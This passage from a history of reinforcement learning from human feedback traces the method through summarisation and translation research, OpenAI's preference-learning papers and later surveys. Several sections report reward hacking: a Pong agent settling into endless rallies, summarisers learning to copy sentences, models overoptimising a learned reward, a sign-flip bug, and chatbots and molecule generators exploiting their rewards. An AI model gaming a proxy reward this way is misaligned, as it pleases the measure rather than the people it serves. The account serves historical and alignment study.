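A second experiment better isolates the effect of the reward. The full version of ExtAbsRL has one part that picks sentences and another that rephrases them. Böhm and colleagues retrained the first part, rewarding each new sentence by how much it raised the learned reward of the whole summary. Three people compared the results on 20 articles. The average rating rose from 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward to 2.20 with the learned reward, and the retrained system received the higher rating for 75% of the articles,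 against 15% for the original. The sample was small, but the difference was statistically significant. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2.

The new reward could not correct errors from the part of the system that rephrases sentences, because that part had learned from reference summaries and was not trained with the reward. For example, one article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was late for a workout. The summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

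Böhm and colleagues stress how little data they needed, comparing their 2,500 ratings with the 287,000 pairs of articles and reference summaries used to train the leading systems. This comparison slightly understates the data behind their method, because each of the 2,500 ratings was an average of five people's ratings, and the method used BERT, which had learned from far more text than either dataset contained.

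This work resembles RLHF more closely than the Heidelberg study does in two respects. It builds the reward model on a pretrained language network, and it uses human judgements to test whether the final output improved. It has no KL penalty, but one was less necessary because both systems choose among sentences that journalists wrote. Reinforcement learning therefore could not make them produce the kind of broken text that Salesforce's summariser produced.

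### What the researchers wanted, and who paid

Böhm and colleagues said their goal was "human-appealing summaries". Gao and colleagues had written more generally that ROUGE and hand-made formulas cannot "precisely reflect real users' requirements", and that such rewards can badly mislead a summariser.

That comes close to stating the alignment problem for one task, since the system optimises a measure that differs from what its users want. The Darmstadt researchers proposed learning the reward from people, as Christiano and colleagues had done. But the harm the Darmstadt researchers had in mind was a bad summary. They suggested extending the method to translation, sentence simplification and dialogue, and did not discuss what might happen if a more capable system optimised the wrong reward.

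They do not use "alignment" in the safety sense either. The closest term is "encoder-aligner-decoder", which Böhm and colleagues mention when describing how ExtAbsRL rephrases sentences. The aligner relates words in the output to words in the input.

The German Research Foundation supported the 2018 APRIL paper, RELIS and *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* through a project called QA-EduInf. RELIS and *Better Rewards* also had money from the German-Israeli Project Cooperation programme, and two of Böhm's co-authors on *Better Rewards* were at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. No safety organisation appears in any of the acknowledgements.

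### Fifteen days apart

Böhm and colleagues put their paper online on 3 September 2019. On 18 September, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI followed with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They also trained a reward model on human judgements and then used reinforcement learning, partly on the same collection of news articles. They called Böhm and colleagues' paper "concurrent work" and said that it examined the learned reward and summariser in more detail, while they were interested in learning from human feedback more generally and on a larger scale.

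OpenAI is very unlikely to have taken its method from the paper by Böhm and colleagues, because the fifteen days between the two papers were far too few to plan such a project, collect some 60,000 human judgements for the summarisation experiments and write up the results. Böhm and colleagues could not have borrowed from OpenAI's finished paper, because theirs came out first. The two groups could have shared drafts or talked earlier, but nothing in either paper suggests that they did.

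The dates don't show that the groups worked in ignorance of each other, and their citations show that they did not. Ziegler and colleagues cite the longer APRIL paper, along with the Heidelberg reliability study and Maryland's simulations. Darmstadt had been reading safety researchers for at least a year:

| Darmstadt paper | Cites Christiano and colleagues (2017)? | Cites their 2018 follow-up on Atari games? |
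|---|---|---|
| APRIL, 2018 | Yes | No |
| APRIL, longer version, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| RELIS, 2019 | No | Yes |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | No | No |

The paper that most resembles RLHF thus cites neither of these works. Three of its authors, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, had nevertheless cited Christiano's team in 2018, so they knew by then that a reward model fitted to human preferences could be used to train a reinforcement learning system.

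The summarisation researchers may have learned these methods without Christiano's team. Gao and colleagues took their preference model from Bradley and Terry's 1952 article. In their longer paper, they credit the idea of pairing each new summary with an old one to 2016 robotics work by Christian Wirth and others. In their 2018 paper, they thank Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz, who had co-written a 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning. Böhm and colleagues relate their reward learning to Heidelberg's work on bandit feedback and to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed good behaviour. For inverse reinforcement learning, they cite a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, published fourteen years before Russell's essay on value alignment.

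The groups drew on some of the same research, and each knew some of the other's earlier work. In 2018, Gao and colleagues listed Christiano's Atari experiments as preference-based reinforcement learning and wrote that the Heidelberg group's method and their own "can both be viewed" as belonging to that category. So a category covering both the translation work and the safety researchers' work existed before RLHF became famous. It was a technical category, and belonging to it didn't depend on the researchers' motives.

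The arrival of new pretrained language models may explain the timing. BERT came out in October 2018 and GPT-2, which OpenAI used, in February 2019. Both made it easier to learn a reward from a modest number of judgements, as the difference BERT made in Darmstadt suggests. The two groups already knew how to learn from preferences, so they could well have seen the same opportunity within months of each other.

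Both groups also had the same complaint about existing rewards. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that rewards computed by a program can be "poor proxies for our true goals", and Böhm and colleagues at Darmstadt objected to ROUGE for the same reason. But the OpenAI researchers wanted better rewards to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks", while the Darmstadt researchers wanted them to produce better summaries.

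## OpenAI's safety researchers turn to text, 2017 to 2020

The OpenAI researchers who published fifteen days after the Darmstadt group had worked on video games and simulated robots before turning to summarisation. Unlike the translation and summarisation groups, they presented their work as a contribution to AI safety, starting with their first paper on human preferences in 2017.

### Clips of games and robots

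Christiano and colleagues begin with tasks such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to write a reward for this in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough substitute often rewards the wrong behaviour. They cite warnings about misalignment from Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote this paper. They write that communicating our real objectives to machines would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

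Both organisations behind the paper publicly gave safety as a reason for the work. OpenAI wrote in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to "undesirable and even dangerous behavior", and named DeepMind's safety team as its partner. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (2017) describes the collaboration as research in technical AI safety and, at the end, refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei and Christiano co-wrote.

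The method runs as a loop:

1. The system plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and the software cuts the recording into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or skips the pair.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. A policy gradient algorithm trains the system on the predicted reward, while people go on comparing new clips.

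The researchers averaged three reward models and preferred to ask people about pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed. They also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, since people can make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

With 700 human comparisons for each task, the system did nearly as well on eight robot tasks as one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, it matched or beat ordinary training in some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons made in under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

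They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the system then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Salesforce's summariser and eBay's translation system had also earned high rewards for bad output, and their developers blamed a weak metric and poor ratings. Christiano and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they described the Pong failure, so they saw it as an instance of a general problem. To avoid it, they kept asking people for comparisons throughout training.

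They wrote that they followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and others, one of which introduced a 2012 algorithm with the same name as Darmstadt's APRIL. They also cited the study of a prosthetic arm that the Maryland group cited, and work by Wirth and Fürnkranz, whom the Darmstadt group thanked. They cited no translation or summarisation papers. Much of the resemblance between these groups therefore has a documented common source in earlier research on learning from people.

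### From games to language models

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017. He then researched AI alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. After the work on games, he planned to have a version with language models by the first half of 2018, because he thought language was the most important domain for studying both RLHF and alignment. He writes that his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, using an older kind of network than GPT-2, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who shared his interest in language, joined OpenAI at about the same time and started a larger team to work on it in 2018.

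Christiano wrote this several years later, in answer to arguments that RLHF research had done more harm than good, so he had a motive to stress its connection with safety. But OpenAI had already given safety as the purpose of the research in 2017. If he remembers the dates correctly, OpenAI had planned to train language models on human preferences, and had tried it, before the Heidelberg group published its studies with real people in 2018. The group's first simulations were already available by then, so they could have influenced OpenAI.

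### The best of four

For the project that succeeded, Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a novel, one in a positive mood and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

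Paid labellers, hired through a company called Scale AI, saw four outputs and picked the best. Offering four instead of two spreads the effort of reading the original text over more options. The reward model gives each output $y_i$ for a text $x$ a score $r(x, y_i)$, and the probability that a labeller picks output $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If one of four outputs scores 1 and the others score 0, the model predicts that labellers will pick it 48% of the time, compared with 25% if all four score the same. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual picks as probable as possible.

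The researchers then trained GPT-2 on a reward with two parts:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability the starting model gave the output, and $\pi$ is the probability the model in training now gives it. The second part is the KL penalty. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news articles, so if training has made a summary 100 times more probable, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. They scaled $r$ to have a standard deviation of 1 over the starting model's outputs, so the summary has to score almost half a standard deviation higher to offset the penalty.

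The penalty also changes what training aims for. Under plain policy gradient training, the ideal model puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. With the penalty, the ideal is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two candidates have starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the ideal probabilities with $\beta = 1$ are 0.45 and 0.55. The model shifts towards the higher-reward candidate but still often produces the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal probabilities are 0.004 and 0.996, so a small $\beta$ makes the model's choice depend almost entirely on the reward model.

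According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model learned to judge. In the two style tasks, where the labellers judged only style, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic. The researchers published examples of output from a model trained without the penalty, using an automatic score for positive sentiment as the reward. One continuation includes the words "Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly".

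### What the labellers rewarded

Training a model to write in a given style took little feedback. Labellers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original GPT-2's for 88% of passages when the goal was positive mood and 86% when it was description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. For 77% of passages, labellers also preferred the new model's continuations to those of a model trained with a sentiment classifier, which had learned from Amazon product reviews.

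Summarisation used 60,000 choices, and the results were harder to interpret. For each comparison, three labellers judged the summaries of 1,024 texts. The table shows the share of texts for which most of the labellers preferred the trained model's summary.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
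| The human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues' models produced summaries that beat those of human writers but lost to the first three sentences of the article, so the models had probably not learned to summarise. The researchers found that the models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. They called the models "smart copiers" because they did at least skip greetings and other empty openings.

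The advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model and found that 29 were accurate from the model trained on people's choices, compared with 19 from the model trained on reference summaries. For Reddit posts the figures were 26 and 8. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, so copying was a safe way to please them.

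That does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human summaries, which the researchers themselves found accurate and better at conveying the main point. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the explanation is that labellers wanted to work fast and could do so by selecting any summary that copied. The figures on agreement fit this. Two of the researchers picked the same summary of a Reddit post 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller only 38%, where random picking would give 25%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for researchers and labellers, but its appendix assigns that figure to pairs of labellers.)

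The reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted. Summaries made of copied sentences are harmless, but producing them was a failure of alignment in the researchers' own sense, and it came from the human judgements rather than from a formula such as ROUGE. The GPT-2 experiment supports an objection the Heidelberg group had made a year earlier, that research on learning rewards from people neglected how reliable those people were.

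A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured text that labellers disliked while keeping the English fluent. The researchers had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt the production line.

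### Two kinds of reason in one paper

Ziegler and colleagues give more than one reason for the work. They combine two of them in their abstract, where they use the phrase "practical and safe" about reinforcement learning. In the introduction they say they want to handle language tasks for which reference texts are scarce and automatic scores are poor, a reason that translation researchers at Heidelberg or Maryland could also have given.

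In the conclusion they divide their reasons into "capability" and "safety". On capability, they write that ordinary training does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text, the exposure bias that Ranzato and colleagues had described in 2015. They also quote Salesforce's finding that training on ROUGE alone can harm quality. These capability reasons continue the argument of the earlier translation and summarisation papers.

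The safety half, which has no counterpart there, concerns proposals for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge unaided. In debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from AI systems working on its parts. These proposals depend on machines and people exchanging complex ideas, which people do in language. OpenAI stated the purpose most directly in its announcement, where it said it wanted "to move safety techniques closer to" machines that talk to humans. It added that feedback on language could let developers train for criteria such as not lying.

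The safety reason was not insincere just because there were ordinary reasons too. The same people had been giving the safety reason since 2017, and the paper cites the proposals that the experiment was meant to serve. But the motive cannot be inferred from the experiment alone, because someone who wanted only better summaries could have run it unchanged. The Darmstadt group published a similar experiment that month.

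### Better labellers and larger models

In the next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix the faults of the GPT-2 experiment. They chose summarising Reddit posts as the main task because copying the opening sentences works poorly on them. They first trained models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, on human-written summaries. Labellers chose between two summaries, instead of four as before.

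The largest change was in how the researchers worked with labellers. In the GPT-2 project, labellers had judged new summaries continuously while the model was training, and researchers often discovered bad work only after the run. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected judgements in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

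The researchers used about 65,000 comparisons to train models whose summaries labellers often preferred to those written by Reddit users. Labellers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size trained only on human-written summaries. The larger model trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to like, but its summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. It also produced good summaries of news articles without further training.

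The same kind of labellers produced the training data and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues had called such a test "perilous", since success may show only that a model has learned its labellers' habits. The labellers' high agreement with researchers answers part of this worry, but it does not show what other readers would have thought. The experiment also cannot show that feedback was the best use of the money. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of labellers' time and could not afford to collect a comparable set of high-quality human summaries. Training on those summaries might have closed some of the gap.

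Tests of the reward model were encouraging. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when a model trains too hard against such a reward. They trained a series of models with different KL penalties, so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. As the models moved further away, labellers liked the summaries better at first, but then the summaries got worse even though the reward model predicted that they would improve. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Selecting summaries for high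 ROUGE scores had the same effect, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

The disagreement about Salesforce's summariser was over whether to blame ROUGE or the optimisation of any imperfect measure. In this experiment, a much better measure delayed the failure but did not prevent it. That supports the safety researchers' view that the optimisation was to blame, though the experiment covers only one task.

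Like its predecessor, the paper gives both ordinary and safety reasons for the work. The abstract opens with the limits of existing data and metrics. Later, Stiennon and colleagues say that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated their methods "in part". In a discussion of broader impacts, they say that their primary motive was to align systems with their designers' preferences. They note that a false statement in a summary is easy to notice and does little damage, but they expect mistakes to become harder to spot and more dangerous as systems grow more powerful.

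Stiennon and colleagues had also widened their vocabulary. They write of a "misalignment" between maximum likelihood training and the quality that people want, and call summarisers that make up facts "misaligned". Ranzato and colleagues had described much the same gap in 2015 as a difference between training and testing. If "misalignment" includes that gap, it includes much of what translation researchers had worked on for years. Stiennon and colleagues did not draw this conclusion or call the earlier papers alignment research, but their usage makes it easier for a later reader to do so.

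### Where the parts came from

OpenAI's researchers name their sources for the main parts of the method, and none of those sources is a paper on translation.

| Part of the method | Where it had been used | Purpose there |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to people's choices | Simulated robots and Atari games | Conveying goals that are hard to write down |
| KL penalty against a pretrained model | Melodies, molecules and chatbots | Keeping what a network learned from data |
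| Pretrained language network | General text | Better results on many language tasks |

Ziegler and colleagues introduce the labellers' choices with the words "Following Christiano et al. (2017)". Several of them had worked on that project, so the citation reflects continuity within one group. The pretrained network came from language modelling, where they credit earlier work by Radford and others. They trained the model with Proximal Policy Optimization, a refined policy gradient algorithm published in 2017.

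The KL penalty came from outside OpenAI. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used it to improve a network that composed melodies. The network had learned from 30,000 songs but tended to wander and to repeat notes. The researchers wrote a reward from rules in a textbook on composition, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. They did not expect these rules to describe good music completely, so they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised the new one for departing from it. They maximised

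$$E[r]/c - D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $q$ is the new network's distribution over melodies, $p$ the original's and $c$ a constant. Multiplying by $c$ gives $E[r] - c\,D_{KL}$, which is the average of OpenAI's reward with $\beta = c$.

In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated passage. After training, almost none did, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A second experiment used the penalty on a network that wrote chemical formulas for possible drugs, and raised the share of valid molecules from 30% to 36%. During development the network exploited the reward by repeating "N" or producing long chains of carbon atoms, so the researchers added more penalties by hand.

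Jaques and colleagues had translation in mind when they explained why the penalty was needed. They discussed MIXER and the actor-critic system from Montréal, and objected that reinforcement learning overwrites what those networks had learned from data, which does harm if the reward is incomplete. Dzmitry Bahdanau, one of the co-authors, had led the actor-critic work earlier that year.

This is the best-documented route from translation research to RLHF. Translation contributed a problem, which came from training on BLEU. The music researchers offered a remedy, which OpenAI adopted. The remedy came from KL control, a branch of control theory that Jaques and colleagues trace to work from 2007 and later.

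In the second source, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted a chatbot to learn from conversations that had already taken place. They let people chat online with more than 40 models and collected 14,232 exchanges. They computed rewards from the conversation itself instead of asking for ratings, using signals including how positive the user sounded, how much the user typed and how many times "ha" appeared in the reply. The chatbot also earned a reward for asking questions, whether or not they pleased the user.

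One chatbot trained without a KL penalty asked a question every turn and always wrote the longest reply allowed, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. On five qualities rated from 1 to 7, the best of these chatbots scored a total of 14.7, compared with 11.9 for the best one trained without the penalty. Users reacted more warmly to it than to the untrained model, but its quality ratings were no better, so the rewards had left out something that people value in a conversation.

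Jaques and colleagues do not present either paper as work on alignment. They were trying to make better tunes and livelier chatbots, and one standard part of RLHF came from that work. The dialogue paper does open with "safety-critical" domains, and they want to test a chatbot before release so that it behaves appropriately, citing a news story about a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive language from its users. Their concern is the safety of deployed products, and they do not extend it to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals in general. They cite Christiano's Atari work only as an example of asking people to press buttons, which they say does not scale. Google Brain, the MIT Media Lab and a Canadian research council supported the music paper, and MIT bodies supported the dialogue paper.

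### The earlier papers in OpenAI's literature reviews

Ziegler and colleagues place the translation and summarisation papers in what they call a "long literature" on reinforcement learning for language, which they sort largely by the source of the reward. They list the Facebook and Google translation systems, Salesforce's summariser and Darmstadt's RELIS under rewards computed by a program. They describe the Maryland study as training on BLEU with errors added to imitate people, APRIL as an interactive tool, and the Heidelberg reliability study as an experiment with human evaluations. The survey does not describe any of this work as safety or alignment research. The researchers cite the papers on debate and amplification elsewhere, when they explain why language matters for safety.

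They give the translation work less credit in their introduction, where they write that researchers had applied modern reward learning only to "relatively simple simulated environments". By then, as they acknowledge in the same paper's survey, the Heidelberg group had trained a neural reward model on students' judgements and used it to improve a translation system.

Stiennon and colleagues also treat the earlier work as previous uses of human feedback or of automatic metrics. They trace their reward model to "learning to rank", the research that trained search engines to order results using ratings or clicks. But they say they follow Böhm and colleagues as well as the GPT-2 paper, which is the clearest acknowledgement of the summarisation researchers in either OpenAI paper. It is hard to tell how much they took from Böhm and colleagues, because the method they describe is a modified version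 of the one in the GPT-2 paper. Böhm and colleagues' success against ROUGE may have encouraged OpenAI to make the same comparison.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* mistakenly lists the actor-critic paper from Montréal among studies that used human feedback to train translation systems, even though Ryan Lowe co-authored both papers. The actor-critic paper used BLEU, and a few lines later it is listed again, correctly, under BLEU. The other study that the summarisation paper cites for human feedback in translation is the one from eBay, in which training on shoppers' ratings brought no benefit. It does not cite the reliability study, whose reward model is much more like its own.

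Such citations show that OpenAI's researchers knew of the papers, but not that anyone relied on them, because researchers survey related work mainly to show where their own paper belongs. A phrase such as "following", placed at the step where the researchers use an idea, is much better evidence of reliance. Ziegler and colleagues use such phrases for papers by Christiano, Jaques and Radford, but not for any on translation or summarisation.

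The Heidelberg group had also studied whether to collect ratings or comparisons, and found that ratings gave better translations. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that two good labellers use the scale differently, a problem the Heidelberg researchers had dealt with. Ziegler's team gave up ratings, citing their own early experiments. Stiennon and colleagues support the same choice with a 2019 paper on evaluating dialogue. If the Heidelberg study had guided the design, one would expect these papers to mention its contrary result, but neither does.

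One group may still have influenced the other through people such as Lowe. Bahdanau was another link, having co-written a 2018 paper on learning rewards with Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the Atari paper. Neither connection shows that a technique for training on feedback passed from one group to the other.

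## How later papers, surveys and textbooks tell the history

In their 2019 literature review, Ziegler and colleagues described the translation and summarisation papers as earlier experiments in rewarding text. Three years later, ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and far more people wanted to know where the method came from. Six accounts from 2022 to 2026 show how later histories treated the earlier papers by groups outside OpenAI.

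Two of the accounts come from companies that build chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI later used for ChatGPT with small changes. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described an assistant built at Anthropic. Two more are surveys. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) covers human feedback for text generation, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on control tasks such as games and robots.

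Nathan Lambert, who has trained many openly available models with RLHF, wrote or co-wrote the other two. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the ideas behind reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook that came out in print in July 2026, includes a short history.

Later writers can leave out the earlier papers, count them as early RLHF, or call them alignment research. In these accounts, they often leave the papers out and never call them alignment research outright.

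| Account | Where it starts | Earlier translation and summarisation papers | Does it call them alignment? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Simulated robots and Atari games | Translation is "similar work"; one Darmstadt summariser is RLHF | Only through a heading | Absorption, for summarisation |
| Bai and colleagues | Other assistants of 2022 | Absent from the related work | No | Omission |
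| Fernandes and colleagues | No single start; sorted by type of feedback | Both, several times | Only through a category | Absorption |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Direct human scoring, then preferences in 2011 | Absent from the passage on origins | No | Omission |
| Lambert and colleagues | A logic textbook of 1662 | Absent from the account of language models | No | Omission |
| Lambert | TAMER | Absent from the history chapter | No | Omission |

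Four omissions in six accounts is a rough guide, because the sample is small and limited to prominent accounts, and Lambert wrote or co-wrote two of the four. All six are also about RLHF or human feedback. Relabelling may be more common in surveys of alignment as a whole, such as *AI Alignment* (2023), because authors writing about alignment have more reason to group older work under that name.

### InstructGPT and its predecessors

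To make InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers first trained GPT-3 on the answers, then trained it further using a reward model based on the rankings. Labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues give the history of RLHF in a single paragraph. They write that it was "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", and that researchers then applied it to summarisation. For summarisation, they cite OpenAI's own papers and the one by Böhm and colleagues at Darmstadt. They add that this research was "influenced" by similar projects that used human feedback as the reward in six other areas, including translation. Their examples from translation are a 2018 paper by Kreutzer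 and others and the actor-critic paper from Montréal.

That claim of influence is plainer than any in OpenAI's papers of 2019 and 2020, and two of the people making it were well placed to know. Christiano had led the work on preferences since 2017, and Lowe had co-written the Montréal paper. But the sentence covers nine papers and doesn't specify what OpenAI took from any of them. Ziegler and colleagues credited the KL penalty to Jaques and colleagues' work on dialogue, but there is no similar record for translation, so "influenced" could mean anything from borrowing a technique to reading a paper with interest.

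One of the two translation examples is also wrong, because the Montréal system learned from BLEU. Stiennon and colleagues had made the same mistake in 2020.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the Darmstadt summariser as an application of a technique that came from robots and Atari. A reader would take this to mean that the summariser directly continued the Atari work, but the Darmstadt paper does not support that. Böhm and colleagues cited neither of the Atari papers in it. Three of them had cited Christiano's team elsewhere, so some influence is possible.

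### TAMER as a starting point

"A Tiny History of RLHF", the second chapter of Lambert's book, opens with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method devised by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone. A person watches a software agent and scores what it does, a model learns to predict the scores, and the agent chooses actions with high predicted scores. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2009 paper for TAMER, while *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a 2008 conference paper in its references.

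Lambert moves from TAMER to the 2017 Atari paper and its follow-ups, and then to text. He calls the GPT-2 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues "the earliest work in 2019". OpenAI's summarisation work, InstructGPT and ChatGPT come next. The chapter includes no translation papers, and its only summarisation papers are OpenAI's.

Taken literally, the remark about 2019 is wrong, because Böhm and colleagues put their paper online fifteen days before OpenAI did. Lambert could answer that he meant work on language models, and that the Darmstadt systems were not language models, although their reward used one. He also credits the GPT-2 paper with having "formalized" terms such as reward models and KL distances. That paper did combine them in the form later researchers adopted, but Lawrence and colleagues had already used the term "reward model" for translation in 2017, and Jaques and colleagues had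 published the KL formula for melodies in 2016.

Lambert says that the chapter is "not intended to be a comprehensive review" and that it focuses on work "that led to ChatGPT", and he refers readers who want more to the surveys. A history of a few pages has to leave most things out, but his choice of what to keep is harder to defend. He includes TAMER because it had "an approach similar to modern RLHF". By that standard, the Heidelberg reliability study of 2018 deserves inclusion more, because it contains the core of all three steps of the RLHF recipe and applies them to text.

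If influence is the test, the history naturally begins with Riad Akrour, since Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as two of his papers. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups, including Akrour's, introduced independently in 2011. They also mention TAMER, but as part of an older line of research in which systems learn directly from human scores.

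The two histories disagree about what TAMER learned. Lambert calls it a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues write that TAMER treats a person's score as an estimate of how valuable an action is in the long run. They contrast it with COACH, a later method that treats the score as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. Suppose a robot that usually falls over manages one wobbly step, and its trainer gives it +1. TAMER would take this to mean that the step is a good action, while COACH would take it to mean that the step is better than what the robot normally does, so the same step might earn nothing once the robot walks better. Lambert places COACH "concurrently or soon after" TAMER, but Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2017 paper for it, eight years after TAMER.

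The passage on origins traces the field to preference-based learning but names neither the Darmstadt summarisation group nor the Heidelberg group. With that origin, it ought to include the Darmstadt group, which in 2018 had classed both its own method and Heidelberg's as preference-based learning.

Kaufmann and colleagues' survey defines RLHF broadly enough to include this early work. The definition covers any approach in which human feedback defines the objective, and the accepted kinds of feedback include single scores and signals that people give without meaning to. The ratings from students at Heidelberg easily fit. The survey probably leaves such work out because of its scope. It concentrates on control tasks, papers published after 2017, and reward models that keep learning from people while the system trains, whereas the Heidelberg group collected all its judgements before training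 began.

Kaufmann and colleagues also devote a section to "Framing RLHF for Generative Models as a Bandit Problem", and Lambert writes that the single-step structure of RLHF is "sometimes called a bandit problem". In this framing, the model writes a whole answer and receives one reward for it, which ends the episode. Sokolov and colleagues had described translation in the same terms in 2015. Later researchers may have reached the idea independently, since it follows almost directly from scoring a whole text with one number. Either way, the translation papers would help a reader understand the modern framing.

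Kaufmann and colleagues write that researchers coined "RLHF" later, as an alternative to the older term, and cite papers from 2021 and 2022. But the Maryland group had already used the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in a 2017 abstract. The survey may still be right about when the phrase became the name of a particular method, because the Maryland researchers used it as a description.

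According to the same passage, Christiano and colleagues called their work preference-based reinforcement learning, yet their paper is now "often cited as a seminal reference for RLHF". Later writers have thus applied the label "RLHF" retrospectively even to the work that most of them treat as its foundation. In this case the new label doesn't mislead readers about motives, because Christiano and colleagues had described the same activity under another name and already regarded it as safety research.

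### From control to language

Lambert and colleagues give the longest history. They begin with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil by its probability. They then move through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure and Frank Ramsey's work on probability to the psychology of reward and the mathematics of optimal control.

Lambert and colleagues use this history to argue that RLHF applies tools that assume a well-defined goal where there may not be one. They say the tools of reinforcement learning come from control problems, where engineers can state exactly what success is, such as using the least energy. Human preferences are harder to define because people change their minds, disagree with one another, and may have preferences about their own preferences. The main risk, in their view, is this "domain shift from control to language".

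They date the shift to around 2018. They write that the branch of RLHF concerned with language models "originated with work exploring how technical value alignment may scale", referring to a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others. They call the GPT-2 experiment the "initial work". None of the other five accounts traces the use of RLHF on language models so directly to alignment research.

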